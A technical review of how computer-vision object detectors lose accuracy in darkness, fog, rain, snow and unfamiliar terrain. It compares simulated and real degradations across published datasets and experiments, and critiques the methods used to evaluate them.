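A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has an SNR of 100, and one that collects 100 photons has an SNR of 10. Multiplying the brighter pixel's value by 0.01 to imitate the darker one scales the signal and noise equally, so the SNR stays at 100 instead of falling to 10.

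| Pixel | Mean | Noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Daylight, multiplied by 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Real pixel with 1% of the light | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying the pixel values to darken an image shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the picture is dark but very clean. A pixel in a real photo taken at that light level has ten times as much noise.

The sensor's electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the amount of light. If the read noise has a standard deviation of r electrons, and each of the N photons yields one electron, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) becomes N / √(N + r²). With r = 5, read noise makes almost no difference at 10,000 photons. It lowers the SNR from 10 to 8.9 at 100 photons, and from 3.2 to 1.7 at 10 photons.

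Night also changes the scene itself. Headlights and street lamps add small, very bright areas surrounded by glare, while the rest stays in deep shadow. Colours in the image also shift. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) identifies amplification as one cause, since some standard low-light test images need a gain of 100 to 300, which multiplies small fixed sensor errors by the same amount and tints the picture.

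A better simulation adds noise at the point where the sensor would add it. The recipe in *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) first reverses the camera's processing to estimate the RAW image, meaning the sensor's original readings. It then scales the light by a factor k between 0.01 and 1, adds noise and rounding error, and processes the image again:

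dark image = process(k · unprocess(x) + noise + rounding error)

The order of adding noise and simulating the camera's processing matters because the processing changes the noise. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) notes that simulations do not reproduce this change when they add noise to the finished picture.

#### How much the noise matters

*Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated darkness with real darkness. It paired people in well-lit images with people of similar size in dark ones, then darkened the well-lit images to match. The detector was a Cascade R-CNN that Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) had trained on RAW images, many of them dark, for *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*.

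The detector's mAP was 0.30 on real dark images. On simulated dark images with the gain raised as in the real camera, it was 0.31 with realistic noise and 0.33 without it. Darkening the images without adding noise or gain gave 0.26. Testers who only multiply pixel values by a constant can therefore underestimate how well a detector works in the dark, if the real camera would have brightened the image.

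The gap between simulation and reality was wider at an IoU threshold of 0.75, where the detector scored 0.24 on real images and 0.29 on the realistic simulation. Pais and colleagues suspect that annotators draw less accurate boxes on dark images, which would lower the score on real images even if the simulation were accurate.

A second experiment used 500 brightly lit people and removed light in steps. The table gives mAP against the average number of electrons per pixel inside the person's bounding box.

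| Electrons per pixel | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With the gain unchanged, the detector found no people below 3.5 electrons per pixel. With the gain raised, it kept about two thirds of its score at 3 electrons, where shot noise alone limits each pixel's SNR to 1.7. This is probably because a person covers thousands of pixels, so the network can average out much of the noise. Small or distant people cover fewer pixels, so there are fewer to average. For this detector, whose training data included dark images, low pixel values reduced performance more than noise did.

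### Tests on low-light photographs

Several public collections contain labelled pictures taken in poor light.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | 7,363 | 12 | dark scenes only |
| LOD | 2,230 | 8 | paired daylight and low-light pictures |
| AODRaw | 7,785 | 62 | about half in low light |
| RAOD | 25,207 | 6 | driving by day and in low light |
| ACDC, night part | 487 | 4 (as tested below) | driving at night |

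A score on ExDark alone does not show how much darkness lowers a detector's accuracy, because the dataset has no bright pictures for comparison. *PIEDet* (2026), for example, reports a detector that reaches an mAP of 43.2 on ExDark, but part of the shortfall from 100 would remain in daylight. LOD avoids this problem by pairing dark pictures with bright ones. *RAWild* (2026) describes LOD's dark pictures as extremely dim indoor scenes in which noise is the main difficulty.

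#### Earlier results on ExDark

Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, tested four detectors on COCO photographs, on the same photographs with altered brightness, and on ExDark. They do not report the IoU threshold they used for mAP, and the scores look too high to be COCO's average over ten thresholds, so the differences between scores are more useful than the scores themselves.

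| Detector | COCO | Brightness × 0.2 | Brightness × 3 | ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 73.6 | 69.0 | 64.4 | 51.9 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 62.4 | 49.5 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.5 | 60.8 | 51.0 | 32.5 |

Darkening lowered scores by three to five points, while scores on the real dark pictures in ExDark were 14 to 32 points lower. Part of that gap comes from ExDark's different scenes and classes. Brightening did more harm than darkening, probably because tripling the pixel values turns everything above 85 out of 255 pure white, while dividing them by five still leaves about 50 distinct levels.

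Stored pixel values are not proportional to light, so multiplying them by 0.2 is equivalent to keeping roughly 3% of the light, a loss of about five stops. The strongest low-light setting in the drone test removes slightly less light (4.5 stops) but also adds shot noise, read noise and a blue tint. At that setting, recall fell to exactly zero for Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on both sets of drone images.

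Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not tested which part of their simulation causes the collapse, so noise may not explain the whole difference. A pixel that starts with 10,000 photons still has about 450 after a loss of 4.5 stops, and the detector that Pais and colleagues tested worked well at that level. The drone detectors had trained only on daylight images and their targets were small, which may have contributed. The simulated noise may also be harsher than a good camera's. Stops measure only the relative loss of light, so a test report should also give the number of photons left.

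A check on real pictures gave a similar result. The daylight-trained YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people in 300 night images from VisDrone, a collection of drone pictures. The images showed lit city streets, while the model had trained on staged rescue scenes, so the change of scene probably accounts for some of the misses. Testing the model on daytime pictures of the same streets would separate the effect of the scene from that of the lighting, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not yet run that test.

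#### From clear days to night driving

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested them on night images from ACDC. The table gives each detector's mAP50, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. The last column gives the drop in mAP50 for cars and people alone.

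| Detector | Clear day | Night | Drop | Drop, cars and people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 54% | 27% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.32 | 53% | 28% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.26 | 58% | 33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 50% | 30% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.10 | 63% | 39% |

The average drops of 50% to 63% depend heavily on very few objects. The night set contains 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the average weights each class equally. Detection of buses and trucks fell by 73% to 91%, which makes the average drop larger. The smaller figures in the last column, which are still large, better reflect what a driver would encounter. DETR's last place means little, because its score of 0.28 on clear images suggests that it was poorly trained.

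The change of dataset seems to explain little of the drop in scores, since all five detectors lost 3% or less on ACDC's fog images. For people, YOLO11m's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.36 while its precision stayed near 0.75, so it missed more people without adding many false detections. Faster R-CNN also added false boxes, and its precision on cars fell from 0.48 to 0.18.

### Training on dark images and brightening them

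Detectors lose less accuracy in low light when their training data includes dark images. Li and colleagues trained several models on all the conditions in the AODRaw dataset. From clear daylight to low light, Cascade R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone fell from 37.0 to 31.5 AP, and Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 fell from 26.0 to 22.0, a loss of about 15% for each. Training on RAW images instead of processed ones raised Cascade R-CNN's low-light score only to 32.1.

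Night can remain the hardest condition even for a detector trained on night images. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a detector based on EVA-02, a pre-trained vision model, was trained on every condition in ACDC and scored 25.6 AP at night and 32.3 in clear weather. It scored higher in fog and snow than in clear weather, so these scores partly reflect how difficult each set of scenes is.

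Real night pictures are scarce, so developers often train on artificially darkened ones. The evidence that this works is mixed. When Premakumara and colleagues retrained their detectors with 70% of the images altered in brightness, scores on ExDark rose by 13 to 25 points. But scores on ordinary COCO pictures also rose, by up to five points. The comparison models have the same COCO scores as the original pre-trained ones, so they apparently had no extra training. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training itself rather than the altered brightness.

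Vinaykumar and Kamasani saw much less benefit. They added images with milder simulated darkness to the training set, and recall at the strongest setting rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19. On the real night images, YOLOv11 detected 4 of the 759 people, up from 2.

Another approach is to brighten the image before detection. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) compares detector performance on low-light drone images of damaged bridges and normal-light versions of the same images. YOLOv11m had an mAP50 of 0.31 on the dark images and 0.77 on the normal ones. The best of four enhancement methods raised the dark score to 0.49. Across five detectors, that method recovered between 37% and 51% of the mAP50 lost in low light, while another made YOLOv8n slightly worse. Enhancement can restore brightness and reduce noise,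 but it can only estimate detail that the sensor did not record.

### Thermal and night-vision cameras

Thermal cameras can avoid some of these limits because they record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off and so need no outside light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend them for night searches. Thermal images have drawbacks, including coarse resolution, noise and a shortage of labelled public data. Image-intensifier night-vision devices instead amplify the little light there is, which leaves them subject to shot noise.

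*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) starts from KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with labels for soldiers, tanks, radars and four other classes. The team simulated all the night-vision and thermal images in its test from ordinary photographs.

They made the "thermal" images by converting each photograph to greyscale and colouring it with a palette that runs from dark to bright tones. They made the "night vision" images by raising the brightness and contrast of the greyscale image and tinting it green. A fourth version, ObscuraVision, has light fog, slight motion blur and small changes in contrast. They then trained a separate YOLOv11s model on each version.

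| Version | mAP50 | mAP50–95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated night vision | 0.701 | 0.484 | 0.686 |
| ObscuraVision | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.587 |
| Simulated thermal | 0.680 | 0.466 | 0.681 |
| Greyscale | 0.603 | 0.374 | 0.700 |

The experiment by Shuvo and colleagues cannot support their conclusion that night vision is the best choice when accuracy matters most. A warm engine and a cold one look the same in the simulated thermal images, because the original camera did not record heat. The simulated night images are brighter than the greyscale images they came from, so they do not test detection in the dark either.

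The thermal version's mAP50 was almost eight points higher than the greyscale version's, which is a reason for caution about the scores, because colouring a greyscale picture adds no information. The contrast adjustment may have helped, or the difference may be chance variation between single training runs. Greyscale had the best F1, which reverses the ranking. Because each model was trained and tested on the same kind of image, the scores show how well YOLOv11s learns each style of picture. They don't measure how a detector trained on daytime images performs at night. Shuvo and colleagues report no score for the original colour photographs, so we can't calculate a drop from that baseline.

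## Fog, rain and snow

Fog consists of tiny water droplets. They scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and some daylight into it, so a distant car looks pale and grey.

### The atmospheric scattering model

Most fog simulators calculate both effects with the atmospheric scattering model:

I(x) = J(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β d(x))

J is the value that pixel x would have in clear air, and I is its value in fog. A is the airlight, the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d and the scattering coefficient β, which is higher in thicker fog.

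If a person in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall, the coat and wall are at almost the same distance from the camera. Fog therefore adds the same airlight to both, and the difference between them shrinks to t times its value in clear air. This means the transmission is also the share of contrast that remains. With β = 0.02 per metre, 37% remains at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Meteorologists usually put the limit of visibility where contrast falls to 5%, which happens at a distance of about 3/β, or 150 metres in this fog.

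The table follows a person 1.7 metres tall, seen through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Distance | Height in the image | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 68 pixels | 61% |
| 50 m | 34 pixels | 37% |
| 100 m | 17 pixels | 14% |
| 200 m | 9 pixels | 2% |

Doubling the distance to a person halves their height in the image and squares the fraction of light transmitted through the fog, t, so distant objects lose both size and contrast. Sensor noise does not shrink with the contrast. Simulated fog understates this problem because multiplying the photograph by t also reduces its noise, as in simulated darkness.

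#### Where the distances come from

A uniform fog overlay uses the same transmission t for every pixel, so a person at 10 metres loses the same share of contrast as one at 100 metres. The test then measures tolerance of low contrast rather than of fog. The fog in ImageNet-C has a similar weakness because it is a random cloudy pattern that does not depend on distance.

An ordinary photograph does not record distance, so simulators have to estimate it. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, use MiDaS, a network that estimates which parts of a single image are nearer or farther. MiDaS does not give distances in metres, so their β has no physical unit. It runs from 0.4 to 3.6, while Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with distances in metres, uses values from 0.005 to 0.02. Pouladi and colleagues warn that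 β is therefore not comparable across studies.

Some simulators replace depth with a formula:

d = √max(rows, columns) − 0.04ρ

Here ρ is the pixel's distance from the centre of the image. The fog is thickest in the middle of the picture and thins towards the corners, whatever the scene contains. It is also thicker at the centre of larger images. *PIEDet* applies the formula to Pascal VOC photographs with β = 0.1 and calls the result moderate haze. Those photographs are mostly 500 pixels across, so 11% of the contrast remains at the centre. On a video frame 1,920 pixels wide, the same β leaves 1.3%.

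### How rain and snow differ from fog

A raindrop falling at 7 metres a second moves 7 centimetres during a 1/100-second exposure, so the camera records a streak. A drop on the lens or windscreen stays in place from frame to frame and blurs whatever is behind it. Wet roads reflect headlights and whole cars, which can cause false detections. Snowflakes are opaque, and those near the camera can hide parts of an object, while snow on the ground changes the background. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes driving data that also include icy glass, dirty windscreens and moving wipers. Only distant rain and snow behave much like fog, because the separate drops and flakes merge into a haze.

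The simplest rain simulators draw short slanted lines on a photograph, blur them and darken the picture. In 2019, Halder, Lalonde and de Charette published a physics-based renderer that starts from the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour, so its settings correspond to measurable weather. It also adds the haze of distant drops.

ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions include snow but not rain. To make snow, its code scatters random specks, enlarges them, smears them in one direction and adds them to a whitened photograph. Automold, the simulator that Pettersen and Zhu used, makes snow by lightening the darker pixels, without drawing flakes. Even at its lowest setting, it lightens every pixel in the darkest third of the brightness scale, which probably explains why all four of their detectors lost confidence abruptly at the first step.

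A newer approach uses an image-editing model to change the weather in a clear photograph according to a written instruction, as in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025). Such a model can add wet roads and snow on the ground, which drawn lines and specks cannot. But testers cannot set the severity of the weather in physical units, and the model may alter the objects too.

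### Drone detection in controlled fog

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground, taken from the 318 clear-weather sequences in Anti-UAV300. The detector, YOLOv5m, was trained on 160 sequences and tested on 91 others at ten fog levels, from β = 0.05 to β = 0.14. The scenes and labels are identical at every level, so any change in score is due to the fog.

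Levy Birkental and colleagues trained one version of the detector on clear frames alone and another, which they call fog-aware, on equal numbers of clear and foggy frames, covering all ten levels. They trained each version three times and averaged the results. The table gives mAP over COCO's ten IoU thresholds. Its second column gives the contrast left at the centre of a full-size frame, calculated from the radial formula above, which this simulator also uses.

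| β | Contrast at centre | mAP, clear-trained | Recall, clear-trained | mAP, fog-aware | Recall, fog-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fog | 100% | 0.567 | 0.919 | 0.515 | 0.896 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.373 | 0.745 | 0.496 | 0.862 |
| 0.07 | 4.7% | 0.188 | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.816 |
| 0.09 | 1.9% | 0.088 | 0.187 | 0.408 | 0.760 |
| 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.066 | 0.083 | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.243 | 0.536 |
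| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.251 |

The detector trained on clear images lost a third of its mAP at the lightest fog level and 96% at the heaviest, but even the lightest level is thick fog. The drones are mostly near the centre of the frame, where the simulated fog is densest, because the camera operator kept turning to follow them. At the two highest levels, a drone at the exact centre would differ from its background by less than one of the 255 brightness steps, even if it were black against a white sky, so a detector would have almost nothing to find there. The drones that the fog-aware version still found were probably farther from the centre, where the fog is thinner.

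Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that the steepest drop comes at the onset of fog, but this depends on their uneven scale. The first step in β runs from 0 to 0.05, while each later step is only 0.01. Per 0.01 of β, the clear-trained detector lost about 0.04 over the first step and about 0.09 over each of the next two. The main test does not show how it performs in light fog.

A control experiment used the same transmission everywhere in the frame, which by the formula leaves about 36% of the contrast at the lowest level and 6% at the highest. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.492 at the lowest level and 0.114 at the highest. It apparently keeps most of its accuracy when images lose nearly two thirds of their contrast.

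Image size also affects a comparison with earlier work. WARLearn, a method for adapting detectors to bad weather, had steady scores on Pascal VOC photographs at the same ten values of β. On a 500-pixel photograph, however, those values produce far milder fog, leaving between 33% and 4% of the contrast at the centre. Levy Birkental and colleagues suggest that general objects are easier to see in fog than drones against a plain sky, which may also be true.

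#### Missed drones, false boxes and size

Most of the loss came from missed drones. Levy Birkental and colleagues say that fog did not displace the remaining boxes, because the correct ones kept a mean IoU of about 0.75. This is weak evidence, since a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, so the average leaves out badly placed boxes. False boxes also became more common. At β = 0.08, only about a third of the boxes from the detector trained on clear images were correct.

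In milder weather, nearly all of the added errors seem to be missed objects. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compares simulated scenes of drones in clear air with the same scenes in bad weather. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false boxes hardly changed. Rain had a moderate effect, and falling leaves had almost none.

Levy Birkental and colleagues also expected fog to harm small drones most, but they report that the results do not support this. They compare clear air with the heaviest fog, in which the clear-trained detector scored close to zero on drones of every size. The results in the lightest fog are more informative and match their prediction, with mAP falling by 52% for drones under 50 pixels, 36% for medium ones and 24% for large ones. The radial formula gives a distant drone no more fog than a near one, so the gap would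 probably be wider in real fog.

#### The gain from fog-aware training

Fog-aware training helped at every fog level, and most at β = 0.09, where it raised mAP by 0.320. In clear air it lowered mAP from 0.567 to 0.515, a 9.1% drop. With a single IoU threshold of 0.5, the clear-air score fell only from 0.956 to 0.938, so the fog-aware detector still found nearly all the drones but placed its boxes less precisely. This matters little to someone who only needs to know that a drone is there.

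The training and test fog came from the same simulator at the same ten levels, so the gain in real fog could be much smaller. Levy Birkental and colleagues say the next step is to test on real fog.

In a 2024 test by Munir and colleagues, simulated torrential rain lowered YOLOv5's mAP50 from 95.6 to 47.9, while the heaviest simulated fog lowered it from the same baseline to 4.8. Both results depend on the maximum intensity set in each simulator, so they do not establish that fog impairs detection more than rain.

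### Clouds and corruptions in aerial images

Clouds can obscure pictures taken from aircraft or satellites. He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, built two tests from DOTA, a collection of labelled overhead pictures. DOTA-C applies all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four normally held out for tuning. DOTA-Cloudy adds clouds cut from real satellite pictures. The code subtracts a brightness threshold to isolate the cloud, then blends it into a clear picture. The blending formula has the same form as the scattering model, but its t depends on cloud thickness instead of distance.

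The table gives AP50 for four of the detectors. The fog and snow scores are averages over five severities.

| Detector | Clean | Fog | Snow | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDet | 76.7 | 63.1 | 35.3 | 66.2 |
| RoI Transformer, ConvNeXt-T | 75.0 | 63.5 | 37.0 | 64.5 |
| RoI Transformer, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 26.5 | 60.0 |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 68.4 | 47.9 | 23.3 | 55.1 |

Clouds did the least harm, mainly because they cover only part of a picture, and detections outside the cloud barely changed. Snow did the most harm of the three, but a camera high above the ground would not see single flakes, so the snow score measures resistance to white specks more than performance in winter.

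Changing RoI Transformer's backbone from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T raised its fog score by 14 points but slightly lowered its clean score. He et al. attribute ReDet's good results to features that stay the same when an object is rotated. ReDet also has a different backbone, so its results fit the pattern Michaelis et al. found on ordinary photographs.

### Detectors in real fog, rain and snow

Real weather is harder to test because nobody can photograph the same traffic with and without fog. DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 traffic photographs taken in bad weather, has no matching clear-weather images, so a score on it measures how well a detector performs in bad weather but not how much worse it performs than in clear weather.

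*ACDC* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland in fog, rain and snow and at night, with only one condition in each recording. They kept the stretches where the condition was intense, then drove the same routes in clear daylight and used satellite positioning to match the images. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the original video to label areas they had been unsure of.

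Mahin and colleagues, whose night results appear above, also tested their five detectors on ACDC's other conditions. The table gives the mAP50 of YOLO11m.

| Class | Clear (BDD100K) | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Trucks | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Buses | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

All five detectors did 9% to 13% worse on people in fog. The average over the four classes doesn't show this loss because better scores on trucks and buses made up for it, though the fog images contain only 23 buses. Rain lowered the detectors' average scores by 19% to 35%, and snow by 16% to 24%.

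Buses lost about half their score or more in both rain and snow, while cars lost little. Weather alone is unlikely to explain this difference. Mahin and colleagues compare Swiss images in bad weather with American ones in clear weather, so unfamiliar buses may explain part of the drop. ACDC's own clear images would have made a better baseline. It is also unclear what the rain set contains, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but Sakaridis and colleagues selected only 1,000 and published labels for 500 of them.

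Simulated fog in the drone study left one detector almost unable to detect anything, whereas real fog barely affected five others. Much of the simulated fog was far denser, but labelling probably also contributes to the difference. When a simulator hides a drone completely, its label remains, so the detector is marked as missing it. An annotator cannot draw a box around a car that real fog hides completely, and the clear picture does not help because it was taken on a different day, with other cars on the road. Tests on real fog therefore tend to leave out the objects that fog affects most.

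#### Three detectors on four routes

Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, compared a large YOLOv8 model with two bigger, slower models, the transformer detector Co-DETR and the open-vocabulary model SAM3. They recorded four kinds of route from a test car in different weather and light, and labelled 30 images for each of 25 combinations.

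YOLOv8 averaged 34.2 mAP over the difficult conditions, Co-DETR 53.2 and SAM3 56.1. In fog on the highway, YOLOv8 scored 16.8 and SAM3 55.7. Gohari and colleagues attribute the gap to attention, which lets the larger models use the whole scene when fine texture is missing. The larger models also had far more training, so they would probably score higher in clear weather too.

Only the campus route has images in good light for comparison. YOLOv8's score fell from 41.7 in good light to 36.7 in fog, 38.8 in rain and 30.9 in snow, while SAM3's rose from 49.6 to 68.9 in fog. Fog cannot have made objects easier to see, so the 30 foggy images must show easier scenes, and differences of a few points between conditions mean little.

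Two other choices by Gohari and colleagues affect the mAP scores. They discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5 before calculating mAP, which penalises a detector that finds objects but with low confidence. They also left out objects smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, which fog would hide first.

### Does training on simulated weather carry over?

Simulated weather is easy to produce and comes with exact labels, and detectors trained on it do better in the same simulated weather. Pouladi and colleagues found that including fog in training gave the most consistent improvement. Dehazing, which tries to remove the fog before detection, helped mainly when the detector had trained only on clear images. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement carries over to real fog.

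*HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence. Its dataset has 11,000 drone pictures of traffic with simulated haze and 600 taken in real fog. The simulator estimates the depth of each scene and varies the airlight and β from picture to picture. The table gives mAP for two detectors after different kinds of training.

| Detector | Training images | Simulated haze | Real haze |
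|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | clear | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, with the best dehazing | clear | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| VFNet | simulated haze | 49.5 | 25.6 |
| VFNet | simulated haze, then 400 real | 49.5 | 35.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | simulated haze, then 400 real | 48.7 | 33.4 |

Training on simulated haze raised scores on simulated haze by about nine points. The benefit on real haze seems much smaller, perhaps as little as two points. VFNet trained on simulated haze scored four points higher than Faster R-CNN trained on clear images, but VFNet is about two points better when both have the same training. Training on the 400 real images then added ten points. Some of that gain may come from testing on places the detector had already seen, because Feng, Chen and colleagues do not say that the training and test images come from different flights.

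Dehazing also helped less on real haze than on simulated haze. The best of nine methods improved detection by 5.3 points on simulated haze and 2.7 on real haze. The dark channel prior improved it by 4.5 points on simulated haze but lowered it by 0.9 on real haze. Several methods produced cleaner-looking images without helping the detector much.

Training on simulated data can also make detectors worse. The drone detector performed worse in clear air, and the cone detectors that Pettersen and Zhu tested scored lower in snow.

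Real images may be the better choice if labelling them takes little enough work. Gohari and colleagues used SAM3 to label their remaining recordings automatically, then trained YOLOv8 on those labels. Its average mAP rose from 34.2 to 50.2 without any new manual labels, and its score in highway fog rose by 28.7 points. The largest gain, 32.7 points, came in direct sunlight on residential streets. Better handling of fog, rain and snow cannot explain that gain, so the model must also have learned from the routes and cameras, or become more confident, so that fewer of its boxes fell below the 0.5 threshold.

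Gohari and colleagues recommend adding radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but they tested neither. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite one test, by Mai and colleagues in 2021, of a detector that combines lidar with cameras. Simulated fog lowered its score on moderately difficult objects by about 43 points. Training on a mix of clear and foggy data recovered about 27 of those points but lowered the score in clear air by 8%. Lidar did not prevent a large loss in that test, and the figures do not show how much worse cameras alone would have done.

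## Terrain and background

The terrain around a car can make a detector miss it even when the car is close, well lit and not obscured by weather.

### Contrast, cover and context

The contrast around an object's outline depends on the ground. A sand-coloured truck stands out on grass but blends into a desert track. Rocks, branches and roofs add clutter, which is background detail with edges and textures that resemble parts of an object. Clutter can mask an object's outline or cause the detector to draw a box where there is no object. Camouflage patterns and netting use low contrast and clutter to hide objects.

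Terrain also hides parts of objects, as when a deer stands behind a bush. The detector then has less of the deer to recognise, and a box around the visible part may overlap the annotator's box too little to count as a correct detection.

A detector's prediction draws on an area of the image larger than the box, so a network trained on cows in pastures can learn that grass makes "cow" more likely. This association raises scores on ordinary test images, where most cows stand on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the problem with a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

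Testers can separate these effects by controlling what differs between two pictures.

| Test | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph one object on new ground | object, camera, distance | contrast and clutter |
| Cover a known share of the object | object and scene | hidden parts |
| Paste the object into another scene | the object's own pixels | context |
| Photograph the same classes at a new site | list of classes | all the effects together |

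Of the four methods, pasting isolates the effect of context least well. A brown cow pasted onto pale sand has a new contrast as well as a new context, and the cut edge can itself trigger a detection or interfere with one. A fair control pastes the same cow into a second pasture, so that both pictures have a cut edge.

### Camera traps at new sites

Biologists count wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Because each camera never moves, the same bushes and rocks appear thousands of times in the pictures used to train a network.

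Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten sites and tested on pictures from nine others. For comparison, they also tested on pictures taken at the training sites on odd-numbered days. They had earlier split the pictures at a single date, but this made the test harder because the vegetation and the mix of animals changed with the season.

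| Task | Measure | Training sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal, whole picture | error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Name the animal, cropped to its box | error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Find the animal, single picture | mAP50 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Find the animal, best box in a burst | mAP50 | 84.8 | 84.1 |

The first two rows are for an image classifier and the last two are for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. The classifier made more than twice as many errors at new sites, while the detector's score fell by only seven points. The rule for a correct box covers overlap but not species, so the detector's task was easier because it involved finding an animal without identifying its species.

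Even with most of the background cropped out, errors more than doubled at new sites, so reliance on the wider scene cannot explain the whole gap. It may explain some of it, since the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11 with cropping. But cropping also enlarges the animal in the classifier's input, which makes every picture easier to classify.

The last row of the table shows the detector's results when the tester keeps only the most confident box from each burst of up to five pictures, taken at about one per second. This almost closed the gap between old and new sites. The background hardly changes within a burst, but the animal moves, so it may step out from behind a bush or into better light. If unfamiliar context were the main cause of the misses, extra pictures of the same place should have helped less. Poor views seem a more likely cause, and Beery and colleagues traced many misses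 to dim light, blur, small size, cover and natural camouflage.

The detector was still far from ready for unsupervised use. With the threshold low enough to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of its boxes were correct.

Quadrupling the number of training pictures from the same sites raised the classifier's accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimate that the classifier would need 20 times as many examples of each species to bring its error rate at new sites down to its rate at familiar ones. That estimate is rough because it comes from trend lines that fit the data poorly.

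### Satellite images from other climates

All 20 traps were in one region. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) tests detectors across the world's climate zones. It sorts xView's satellite images into tropical, dry and temperate zones and keeps the 16 classes that are common enough in all three. Each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a car is about 15 pixels long.

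They trained six detectors on each zone separately. To calculate a drop, they compared a detector trained on the test zone with the same design trained elsewhere. Both versions are tested on the same pictures, so differences in difficulty between zones cannot cause the drop. The table gives the results for Grounding DINO, the best of the six, from the paper's supplement. The scores are mAP over COCO's ten IoU thresholds, in percent.

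| Training zone | Labelled objects in training | Tested on tropical | Tested on dry | Tested on temperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 117,265 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Dry | 43,272 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Temperate | 124,717 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 13.1 |

Training Grounding DINO on one of the other two climate zones, rather than on the test zone itself, lowered its score by an average of 42% on tropical pictures, 46% on temperate ones and only 7% on dry ones. The small loss on dry pictures does not show that detectors transfer well to that zone, because the baseline there is weak. The dry training set has about a third as many objects as the others, and the detector trained on it scored 10.8 on dry pictures, below the 11.4 scored by the detector trained on temperate ones.

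The tropical and temperate training sets are nearly the same size, so they give the fairest comparison. Training in the other zone lowered scores by 37% on tropical pictures and 45% on temperate ones. These are large drops, but scores were low even when the training and test zones matched.

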